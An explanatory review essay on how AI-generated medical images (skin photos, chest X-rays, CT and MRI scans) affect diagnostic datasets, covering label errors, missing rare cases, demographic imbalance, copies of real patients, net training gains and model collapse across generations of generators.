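General-purpose image generators used to be very bad at depicting skin conditions. In June and July 2024, Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues asked four generators for photographs of people with each of 20 common skin conditions, and collected 4,000 images in total. Two dermatology residents scored a random 200 and rated 15% as accurate, according to Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*. Stable Diffusion did best at 22.5%, and Adobe Firefly scored less than 1%.

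Those generators are now old, and the study had no real photographs for comparison. *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two similarly old generators but included real photographs. Six dermatology residents and attending physicians gave the intended diagnosis for 25% of the images from DALL-E 2 and 57% of those from its successor, DALL-E 3. They correctly diagnosed only 72% of the real photographs, so some of the apparent errors in the synthetic images come from readers' mistakes or from diseases that are hard to recognize in a single picture.

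In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) ran a similar comparison on scans. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, judged whether chest X-rays matched their labels. The X-rays came from the MIMIC-CXR collection, a GAN, and the diffusion model RoentGen, with 20 images for each combination of source, finding and label. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often readers saw the finding when it was labelled present, and the second is how often they saw it when it was labelled absent.

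| Finding | Real | GAN | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 70% / 5% | 61% / 2% | 83% / 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 85% / 30% | 93% / 20% | 100% / 47% |
| Atelectasis | 48% / 37% | 40% / 21% | 92% / 78% |
| Lung opacity | 42% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 27% / 38% |

If a label is useful, readers see the finding much more often in images labeled as having it than in images labeled as not having it. Both generators did well on pleural effusion, with gaps about as wide as for real images or wider. Both failed on lung opacity, a hazy or white area in the lung. Readers saw it in 7% of the GAN's images whether or not the label said it was there, and saw it more often in RoentGen's images when the prompt was "No lung opacity" than when it was "Lung opacity".

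The test provides little evidence about how well RoentGen depicts atelectasis, because the images were only 256 by 256 pixels and readers couldn't adjust the contrast. Readers saw the condition in 78% of the RoentGen images that were supposed to be free of it, but they also barely distinguished real images with atelectasis from those without it (they saw it in 48% and 37%, respectively).

Image-conditioned generation has done better. Two readers who did not know the prompts checked 800 of RoentMod's edited X-rays. For six conditions, they found the requested finding in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (lung mass) of images, but the rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules. Only because of this check could Cooke and colleagues leave emphysema and nodules out of the rest of their work.

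Many of the edited X-rays also showed an enlarged heart that the prompt had not requested. This appeared in 92% of the images prompted for edema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions. A chest X-ray in a public collection usually has labels for a dozen or more findings, and a prompt may mention only one. If an uploader labels an edited X-ray "pneumonia" and marks everything else absent, the pneumonia label is probably right, but the heart label could be wrong up to half the time.

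Newer generators follow their instructions more closely, though radiologists disagree about how closely. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), two radiologists rated how well 150 synthetic X-rays from each of two generators matched their written reports, on a scale from −2 to 2. One gave the newer generator, ChexGen, a mean of 1.41 and RoentGen 0.73. The other gave them 0.49 and −0.14. Both rated ChexGen higher, but the gap between the two radiologists' scores for the same generator was larger than the gap either one found between the generators, so an error rate based on a single radiologist deserves little confidence.

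If a share s of the images with a given label are synthetic, and a share e of those do not show the finding, then s × e of the images with that label are mislabeled, in addition to any errors among the real images. The table uses RoentMod's error rates of 11% for pneumonia and 30% for nodules, and the 85% rate for the 2024 skin images.

| Synthetic share of the images with that label | e = 11% | e = 30% | e = 85% |
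|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15% | 42.5% |
| 89% (800 of 900) | 9.8% | 26.7% | 75.6% |

If 2% of the training images are synthetic, even a very poor generator adds fewer wrong labels than software often does when it extracts labels from radiology reports. The danger is again in rare findings, because synthetic images could make up most of their examples.

Wrong labels also do more harm if the errors are alike. If the mislabeled images have nothing in common, a model may still learn the disease from the correct ones, but a generator may keep repeating the same mistake. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) shows two images that RoentGen produced when asked for pneumothorax without chest tubes. They contain fragments of chest tubes and no obvious pneumothorax. These are only two images from an early generator, but they suggest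 how a shortcut could pass from one dataset to the next. Real X-rays of pneumothorax often include a chest tube, so the generator draws tubes, and a diagnostic model trained on its output would learn to look for them even more.

The simplest defense is to look at the images. *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* excluded generated images that contained no polyp before testing the rest. Someone who generates thousands of images to fill out a dataset may not check them.

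### Missing forms of disease and missing patients

Synthetic images with correct labels can still mislead a model if they show only the most typical cases. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) took classifiers trained on real images and tested them on about 50 synthetic examples from each of several generation methods. The classifiers recognized the synthetic examples more often than matched real ones, and the researchers conclude that generators tend to produce simplified, standard cases. But they picked the examples by hand, which may have favored clear ones. Myong's radiologists also diagnosed synthetic X-rays more accurately than real ones, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

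Generators also reproduce rare forms of disease poorly. *CheXGenBench* (2025) compared 11 image generators on chest X-rays and found that even the best did poorly on uncommon findings. The polyp generator could not reliably make lateral spreading tumors, which grow flat along the wall of the bowel.

When synthetic scans leave out unusual forms of a disease, they distort both the model and its test score. Suppose 80% of patients have the typical form of a disease and 20% have an unusual one. A dataset of 100 real cases would then have 80 typical cases and 20 unusual ones. Adding 800 synthetic cases, all typical, cuts the unusual form's share from 20% to about 2%, and its influence on training shrinks accordingly.

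If the resulting model detects 95% of typical cases and 40% of unusual ones, its sensitivity would be about 94% on a random sample of this dataset. In real patients it would be 84%, because the unusual form is nine times as common among them as in the dataset.

The same thing can happen to groups of patients. In Joerg's study, only 10.2% of the 4,000 skin images showed dark skin. Adobe Firefly, which did worst on diagnosis, produced 38.1%, close to the share in the US population, while the other three generators produced between 3.9% and 8.7%. None of the 20 images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 showed an older person. Radiologists can't check scans this way by eye, because they can't see a patient's race in an X-ray. Networks can often detect it, though, and preliminary work by Gichoya and colleagues found that synthetic scans also contain signals of race.

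The theory in Odunlami and colleagues shows how a model trained mostly on synthetic images can fail on patients those images underrepresent. Suppose a group makes up 10% of real patients but only 1% of the synthetic images. Every error on that group counts ten times as much in the clinic as in a test on synthetic images, so a model that is wrong on 1% of synthetic images could be wrong on 10% of real patients. If the group is missing altogether, no number of synthetic images can limit the model's errors on it. In a contaminated dataset, the real images still provide some examples of the group, so the effect is weaker.

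A developer who knows what a dataset lacks can fill the gap with synthetic images. Khosravi and colleagues cite evidence that newer generators can learn to depict a small group from as few as 20 examples if the whole dataset is large. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 synthetic slices, balanced across demographic groups, to real training data. The classifier's score for the worst-served of ten groups rose from 0.17 to at least 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain required at least 40,000 real slices, and with only 500, the same synthetic slices made the classifier worse. The researchers chose the balance of groups themselves, whereas the mix of patients in unmarked images depends on whatever the generator produced by default.

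### Copies of real patients

Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, measured how often generators of brain scans reproduce a training image instead of making a new one. They trained a diffusion model on 774 CT scans of patients with bleeding in the brain and generated 50 new scans. Two senior raters compared each synthetic scan with the most similar training scan and judged 45 of the 50 to be copies, meaning the anatomy or disease was the same apart from minor differences.

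To check more scans, the researchers used a method that measures how unusually close a synthetic scan is to one training scan:

1. Measure the distance between the synthetic scan and every training scan. For the automatic check, the researchers compared numerical features from a network trained on medical images.
2. Find the 50 closest training scans and average their distances.
3. Divide the smallest distance by that average.

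If the closest training scan is at a distance of 2 and the average distance is 20, the ratio is 0.1, and the synthetic scan is probably a copy. If the closest is at 18, the ratio is 0.9, and no training scan stands out. Among the 50 scans the raters had checked, every copy had a ratio of 0.11 or less and every other scan had a ratio of at least 0.39. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.25, generated 1,000 more scans and flagged 905 of them.

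Copying was much rarer in a second test, in which a GAN was trained on 1,782 MRI scans of the arteries at the base of the brain. The raters judged five of 50 synthetic scans to be copies. No cut-off on any measure separated these perfectly from the rest, and the best measure was about 80% accurate when copies and other scans were given equal weight. The copies matched their originals more closely in how the arteries branched than in individual pixels. For each synthetic scan, the raters saw only the training scan that one measure had ranked closest, so they may have missed some copies.

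Aydin and colleagues suggest that the CT generator copied so much because it was a large model trained on few scans. The scans also came from only 387 patients, each scanned twice within 24 hours, which may have encouraged copying too. The two tests used different types of generator, numbers of scans and image sizes, so they can't show which of these mattered most. Poor image quality isn't a warning sign, since *CheXGenBench* found a high privacy risk in chest X-ray generators whether their images were good or bad.

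If copies end up in a dataset with their originals, the train-test overlap can be large. Suppose someone combined the 774 real CT scans with the 1,000 synthetic ones, and a developer held back a random fifth, about 355 scans, for testing. About 181 of these would be copies, and about 145 of those copies would have their originals in the training set. At least 41% of the test scans would show a patient who also appears in the training set. If the model were right about all of those and 80% of the rest, it would appear to be 88% accurate.

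Splitting the collection by patient identifier would not prevent this. The effect on the model itself is milder. If the copies are labeled correctly, they mostly give extra weight to the patients the generator reproduced.

Copies also show why resemblance to real data is a poor measure of the value of generated data. *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) scores generated data by how much it improves a classifier compared with the same number of additional real examples. If real examples would raise the classifier's score from 0.70 to 0.80 and generated ones raise it only to 0.72, the generated data gets 0.2. In controlled experiments, which did not use scans, Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of the generated data with copies of the training data. As the share of copies grew, the generated data mixed more closely with the real data, but the classifier gained less from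 it because the copies, though as realistic as possible, contained nothing new.

Researchers who know which of their images are synthetic can check for copies before they test a model. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) compared 1,727 synthetic face images with the 558 real images in its test set and found no duplicates. On a scale where 1 means identical features, the synthetic images had a median similarity to the test images of 0.59, compared with 0.67 for real training images of other people.

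If synthetic images are unmarked, a developer would have to compare the whole test set with the whole training set to look for copies. This would find near-exact copies like those of the CT scans, but the copied arteries would be much harder to find.

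## Net gains and losses from training on synthetic scans

Synthetic scans can worsen a diagnostic model's performance, but they can also improve it, especially when real scans are scarce. Nearly all the researchers who have measured the net effect were trying to improve a model. They made or chose the synthetic images themselves, decided how many to use, and tested the model on scans from real patients.

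### Results across 160 studies

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2020 and September 2025 and found that models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. The review's main figure for this gap comes from segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumor instead of identifying a disease.

Researchers score a model's outline against an expert's with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. Training on synthetic images alone lowered the Dice coefficient by a median of 10.2%. If that is a relative change, a model scoring 0.80 would fall to about 0.72.

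Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped. The median gain was 4.3% in accuracy, 5.3% in sensitivity and 4.0% in AUROC, but only 1.2% in the Dice coefficient.

These gains are probably overstated. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low risk of bias, and they could not pool the results because too many studies left out basic statistics. Researchers whose synthetic images made no difference also have less reason to publish. The medians mostly describe older technology, because 119 of the studies used GAN-based generators.

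### Replacing real scans with synthetic ones

In 2026, a group studying AI-generated contamination of medical data trained classifiers on either 5,000 real chest X-rays or 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on the same 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on synthetic X-rays did worse on most findings. Their AUROC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for pleural effusion and fractures.

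The group estimated that losses of this size would lower sensitivity by about 5% to 10% at the same specificity, but the drop could be larger. If the model's scores for diseased and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off gives a specificity of 87%, a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers sensitivity from about 53% to 35%.

This experiment has several weaknesses. The test set had only 500 patients, and if 25 of them had a fracture, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.11. The synthetic images were only 128 by 128 pixels. The generator took no prompt, so the labels must have come from another source, probably software. The group had also built a chain of generators, each trained on the previous one's output, and did not specify which one made the 5,000 images in this comparison. If it was a later one, the result exaggerates the harm from a single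 round of generation.

The loss also depends on the dataset. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT* (2026) compared classifiers trained on real, synthetic or mixed data to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. On one public dataset, the synthetic-only and mixed-data classifiers had only slightly lower AUROCs than the real-data classifier. On another, the synthetic-only classifier was clearly worse than the real-data classifier, and the mixed-data classifier fell between them.

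*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested the effect of replacing more and more of the real training images with synthetic ones. A blastocyst is an embryo about five days old, and clinics grade its appearance under a microscope before choosing which one to transfer. Accuracy declined as the synthetic share grew, by amounts that differed from model to model, whereas the similar experiment on bone marrow images found almost no loss.

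### Adding synthetic scans to real ones

The group that compared 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic X-rays also added 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones. The classifier then detected some findings slightly better and others worse. In *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026), accuracy on 1,600 real scans was 96% with or without synthetic training images, and the AUROC fell from 0.9954 to 0.9942 with them. The classifier already had little room to improve, so this test could not have shown much benefit.

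Adding synthetic images can also reduce a model's accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, added 3,000 synthetic brain MRI images to 2,000 real ones, and accuracy fell for all three networks they tried. They also added 2,050 synthetic chest X-rays to 1,150 real ones to train models to recognize an enlarged heart, and accuracy fell for at least one of the three.

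A shortcut might explain the heart result. About 70% of the real X-rays showed an enlarged heart, compared with 39% of the synthetic ones, so a network could have learned to treat traces of the generator as a sign of a normal heart. The same shortcut can't explain the brain result, because half of the real images and half of the synthetic ones showed a tumor.

Liu and colleagues suspect that synthetic images can make training worse because of their fine detail, where generators leave the traces that detection software uses. They adjusted each synthetic image's high-frequency detail to match the statistics of similar real images, then restored the picture quality with a network trained only on real images. They also processed the real images, including the test images, the same way. After this correction, adding synthetic images improved every network on every measure they reported. However,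 the tests used only 600 brain images and 200 X-rays, and the method requires a set of images known to be real.

The best amount of synthetic data varies widely. *DiffKD-DCIS* (2026) used breast ultrasound to predict whether a cancer that seemed confined to the milk ducts would turn out to be more serious. The researchers trained the model five times at each of several ratios of synthetic to real images. Its AUROC peaked at six synthetic images for every real one and fell sharply beyond eight.

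In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), detection performance peaked on both internal and external tests when the researchers added synthetic images equal to 10% of the real ones. Adding more did not improve it further, even though specialists could distinguish the synthetic images from real ones only at about chance level (AUROC 0.507).

Synthetic images also take up training time. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, adding synthetic images left fewer real images in each batch, so networks trained for a similar number of steps made substantially fewer passes through the real data. The researchers also warn that scans from the same patient may appear on both sides of the public dataset's split, which would inflate the scores of every classifier, including those trained only on real scans.

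### The best results for synthetic X-rays

The RoentGen team has the most extensive evidence in favor of synthetic training data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on about 66,000 real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and up to 565,154 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic set, they wrote prompts that paired the findings from real radiology reports with each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

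The researchers tested each classifier on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and on four external datasets. The mixed approach trained the classifier on real and synthetic images together, while the two-stage approach trained it on synthetic images first and then only on real ones. The table gives the AUROCs when all the data was used.

| Test set | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
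| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| Mean | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.744 |

The classifier trained on the mixed set, which was 89% synthetic, did as well as the real-only classifier on patients from the same hospital and better on three of the four external datasets. The gain leveled off at about 300,000 synthetic images. The classifier trained only on synthetic images also did fairly well, scoring 0.756 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.753 on PadChest. This is strong evidence that a diagnostic model can perform well when a large share of its training data is synthetic.

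Training the classifier on synthetic images first and real ones second worked best, perhaps because the real images could correct what it had learned from the synthetic ones. Trained this way, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000 without synthetic images. But the generator had learned from about 68,000 real X-rays and their reports, so the approach reduces the need for real X-rays only for developers who receive synthetic images from someone with more data.

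The gains depend on the quality of the synthetic images. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* tested adding two synthetic X-rays for every real one from MIMIC-CXR. With images from ChexGen, the newer generator, the average AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.801 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.708 to 0.734 on VinDr-CXR. With images from the original RoentGen, the gains were too small to rule out chance. Adding more than two synthetic images per real one brought little further benefit.

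ChexGen was trained on about 960,000 real X-rays from eight public datasets. Some came from Vietnam, as did the VinDr-CXR test images, so the external test images were closer to the generator's training data than to the classifier's. The synthetic images may have helped partly by passing on information from hundreds of thousands of X-rays that the real-only classifier was not trained on.

### "Synthetic trust" and the case for filling gaps

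Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) are more cautious in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*. They define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data, based on the assumption that the data preserve the medical accuracy and variety of real patient data. They give the example of 1,000 synthetic records generated from only ten Native American patients. The dataset looks large, but it contains no more information about how Native American patients differ from one another than the original ten records.

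They suggest checking that the synthetic data differ from the real data by no more than about 10%, that sensitivity in underrepresented groups drops by no more than 5%, and that the risk of re-identifying a patient is at most 1%. They wrote about tables of patient data and explicitly excluded images, so their article applies to scans only by analogy, though the problem of generating many synthetic patients from a few real ones is the same.

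Researchers who use synthetic scans to make models fairer can reply that their models improved for real patients in the groups concerned. Moroianu and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave sick patients a "No Finding" result. Two-stage training narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates by an average of 19.3%. Among groups defined by sex and race in CheXpert, for example, the gap fell from 0.123 to 0.099. The ChexGen team added synthetic X-rays of underrepresented groups, which raised the F1 score for the worst-served racial group from 0.321 to 0.394. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

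The results for Asian patients were mixed. Moroianu's team had 2,452 real training X-rays of Asian patients and generated 97,903 synthetic ones, about 40 times as many and the largest increase for any group. On CheXpert, the two-stage classifier improved for all eight groups defined by sex and race, but on MIMIC-CXR it improved for every group except Asian women. The added images therefore did not guarantee a measurable gain, though that subgroup may have been too small to reveal one.

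The argument for using synthetic images for scarce diseases is that they help most when there are few real ones. The ChexGen team trained a classifier on only 1% of the real MIMIC-CXR training data. Its average AUROC was 0.591 when it started from a network trained on everyday photographs and 0.761 when it started from one trained on synthetic X-rays. The AUROC for fractures rose from 0.435 to 0.642. But these are common findings that were scarce only in the classifier's training data, and the generator had learned from far more examples. The team acknowledges that ChexGen's performance on rare conditions needs more testing.

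### Why these results don't carry over to contamination

Documenting that training images are synthetic does not change how a network learns from them if the images, labels and proportions stay the same, because the documentation is not part of the network's input. It does change what the developers can do. According to Shahriyar and colleagues, generated X-rays can be valuable when declared, but the same images become unsupported evidence when someone submits them as records of real exams.

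Moroianu's team took precautions that someone who uploads a folder of generated pneumothorax X-rays may not have taken. They kept the mix of diseases the same in the synthetic images as in the real ones, so a model had little opportunity to learn the shortcut "synthetic means diseased." They used software to check each image's apparent sex, race and age against the prompt, and discarded 9.4% of the prompts after repeated failures. This filter did not check for the disease, but the team had compared versions of the generator partly on whether existing classifiers could find the requested diseases in its images.

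Developers also can't use the two-stage approach with unmarked images, because they can't tell which ones to use first. A contaminated dataset corresponds to the mixed column of the table, where the average gain was 0.019 instead of 0.045, but only if its synthetic images are as good and as well balanced as Moroianu's.

Developers who add synthetic images on purpose can also try several ratios, as in the ultrasound study, and drop the images if the model gets worse. Published results therefore tend to reflect the best of several attempts. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset contains synthetic images has no reason to compare models trained with and without them, so any harm stays in the finished model.

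Above all, these researchers tested on real patients, whereas a random split of a contaminated dataset puts synthetic images in the test set too.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that simulates realistic contamination. The replacement tests on embryos and bone marrow varied the share of synthetic images, but the researchers had made those images for the purpose. A more realistic test would add unfiltered images from several generators to a real collection, at shares of perhaps 1%, 5% and 20%. It would take the labels from the prompts, concentrate the images in a few rare findings, and measure how the contamination affects the model's performance on real scans from another hospital.

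Such a test would need separate results for each finding. Moroianu's classifier trained only on real X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.772 on 7,584 internal test X-rays, with a confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.781. If contamination lowered the AUROC for one of the 14 findings by 0.10 and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by 0.007 to about 0.765, the lower limit of that interval.

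## Repeated training on generated scans

In the experiments described so far, a generator learned from real scans, and a diagnostic model then learned from the generator's images. If developers train a new generator on a dataset that already contains generated scans, it learns the earlier generator's errors and adds its own, and its images may end up in the next generator's training data. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse, and each round of training a generation.

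Collapse depends mainly on whether real scans stay in the training data. If each generator is trained only on its predecessor's output, quality and variety almost always decline. If real scans remain, the decline is slower and may stop.

### How variety disappears

Collapse can happen even with a very simple model. Suppose a generator describes only the width of the heart on a chest X-ray, using a bell curve. A researcher measures 100 real patients and fits the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the average and variance (the square of the standard deviation) that make the measurements most probable. The researcher then draws 100 synthetic widths from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process.

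The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the measurements and their own average. Because a sample's average lies at the center of that sample, the fitted variance is slightly smaller than the average squared distance to the true average. For n measurements, the expected fitted variance is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve they came from. With n = 100, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, too little to notice. After 50 generations, the expected variance is 0.99⁵⁰ of the original, or about 60%, and very large and very small hearts have become rarer.

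The 60% figure is an average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. A few repetitions in which the variance happened to grow pull that average up, so most end below it. The median is a little over a third of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance constant across generations. However, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance of any single chain still falls to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before collapse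 grows roughly in proportion to n.

The average heart size also drifts. With 100 scans per generation, each new average typically differs from the previous one by about a tenth of the current standard deviation (1/√100), and the data no longer include real patients who could correct the error. After 50 generations of maximum-likelihood fitting, the average is typically about 0.6 of an original standard deviation from its starting value. The generated hearts are then too similar to one another, and their average size is wrong.

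A rare finding can disappear from the training data in one round of generation. If 1 image in 1,000 shows the finding and a perfect generator draws 1,000 new images, the chance that none of them shows it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a generator trained only on those images has no example to learn from, so it can't reproduce the finding.

The table applies a formula from Suresh and colleagues to a chain of generators, each of which copies the frequencies in its training data and makes no other error. The odds in the table depend on how many real images showed the finding at the start, and hardly at all on how many other images were in the collection.

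| Real images with the finding | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | After 4 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 68% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 2% |

Chance in sampling alone therefore removes a finding slowly, unless the collection had only a handful of examples. Real generators can lose findings faster because they also make other errors, two of which Shumailov and colleagues describe. The model may be too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heart widths of infants and adults together produces many in-between widths that few patients have. The training procedure may also miss the best fit the network could achieve. Collecting more data doesn't fix either problem.

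### Replacing the real data or keeping it

Much of the early research used real data only to train the first generation of models. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version. Its perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

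*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, distinguishes a fully synthetic loop, in which each image generator is trained only on its predecessor's images, from a synthetic augmentation loop, in which the original real images stay in the training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that discarding the real data is unrealistic because new data is usually added to old data. They tested both approaches on language models, a generator of molecular shapes, and variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, which they trained on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, quality fell in all three, and the generated faces ended up looking almost the same. When the data accumulated, the quality of the language models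 and the molecule generator remained stable.

For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers, the difference between replacing and accumulating data can be calculated exactly. If a model trained once on real data has a squared error of 1 unit, and every new model learns only from the latest synthetic batch, each generation adds another unit and the error after 100 generations is 100. If the real data is kept and each synthetic batch is added to it, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data at generation i. Its random error moves the model 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds 1.65. Elvis Dohmatob and two colleagues pointed out an intermediate case, in which the data is entirely synthetic but each batch is larger than the last. Successive generations then add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the error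 reaches 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps growing.

Accumulating the data helped the face generators less than it helped the regression. Their error still rose, though much more slowly. The generators kept features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories, details comparable to a small nodule on a chest X-ray.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. It proves, for simple models, that adding real data does not eliminate collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Synthetic data introduces a bias that a larger dataset with the same synthetic share can't average away. Suppose that synthetic hearts are 0.2 cm too narrow on average and make up 1% of a collection. The average width is then 0.002 cm too small, whether the collection has a thousand images or a billion. If heart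 widths have a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the random error in the average of 10,000 images is about 0.015 cm, so the bias hardly matters. With a billion images, the bias would be nearly all of the error. At a 1% share, the bias is therefore a bigger concern for web-scale datasets than for medical ones.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Gerstgrasser's team asked whether the error stays within a limit, and Dohmatob's team asked whether it falls as low as it would with real data alone. Suppose each generator produces 4 percentage points more male patients than its training data contains, and a share s of that data comes from the previous generator. The second generator inherits 4s points and adds 4 of its own, the third inherits s times that total and adds another 4, and so on. The excess approaches 4/(1 − s) points.

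| Each generator's training data | Excess of male patients after 4 generations (points) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% synthetic, the rest new real scans | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 50% synthetic | 7.5 | 8 |
| 75% synthetic | 10.9 | 16 |
| Everything kept, with one equal batch of synthetic scans added per generation | 8.3 | Rises ever more slowly |
| 100% synthetic | 16 | Keeps rising |

Any steady supply of new real scans limits the excess, but no mixture reduces it to the 4 points of a generator trained only on real scans. In the row where everything is kept, the excess has no limit because every generator errs in the same direction. Gerstgrasser's regression has a limit because its errors are random and partly cancel. Errors in the same direction may be why the faces kept getting worse.

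### When collapse does not occur

Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from the term itself. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Alemohammad's team, for example, trained face generators whose FID doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because they counted any loss of quality. Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because they counted only losses that grow without limit.

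Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst predictions unrealistic because developers don't delete existing data after training a model. They also point out that total collapse can take an extremely long time. If chance in sampling is the only source of error, the number of generations it takes grows with the size of the dataset. A collection of 5,534 X-rays, split evenly between two kinds, would go through about 7,700 generations on average before only one kind remained.

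They do expect models to lose rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast, and they warn that minority groups may suffer most. Their reassurance about overall quality applies to companies that train on web-scale data, add to it constantly and already have copies of the older material. By contrast, a collection of scans of a rare disease may have only a few dozen real cases and gain hardly any new ones.

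Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined when mixing real and synthetic data is enough to prevent collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that real data limits the damage in several families of simple models, and concludes that collapse tends to occur when training has too little natural data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping all the data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, holds that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a collapsed generator almost never recovers. But a developer who has kept the real scans can discard the collapsed generator and train a new one.

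The most relevant of these results for scans comes from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026). Each generation of the model learned from a mixture of new real samples and the previous generation's output, with nothing marking which was which. When 90% of the data was real, the distribution stayed stable throughout. A contaminated dataset is a similar unmarked mixture, but the experiment's conditions were more favorable because the real samples were new in every generation and the researchers controlled the share of real data.

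*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites a result that some real data must be kept in training. It describes collapse in image generators as a shift from making new images to memorizing old ones. If this happened with scans, it would lead to more near-copies of real patients' scans, which one CT generator already produced after a single round of training.

The usual checks can also miss collapse. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. They trained each new generator on 128 pictures, some real and the rest from the previous generator, and slightly altered some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57%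 of their original share.

Two changes had hidden the loss. Blurring caused the classifier to count pictures of other items as bags, while the real bags came to look less like typical bags. A generator could similarly lose the typical appearance of a pneumothorax while software still counted the expected number of them.

### Four generations of chest X-rays

Only one published study appears to have repeatedly trained image generators on synthetic medical images over several generations. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, Hongyu He of the National University of Singapore and colleagues shrank 5,534 real chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained a diffusion model on these and used it to generate 5,534 images. They then trained a new diffusion model, with the same design and settings, on only the generated images,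 and repeated the process until they had four generations of synthetic X-rays.

The FID, measured against the real X-rays, rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 51.3, 78.8 and finally 115.9. The last increase was the largest, so the decline in image quality showed no sign of leveling off. Khosravi and colleagues warn that quality suffers when developers retrain generators on generated images, usually after more than three rounds, but here the FID had more than doubled by the second generation.

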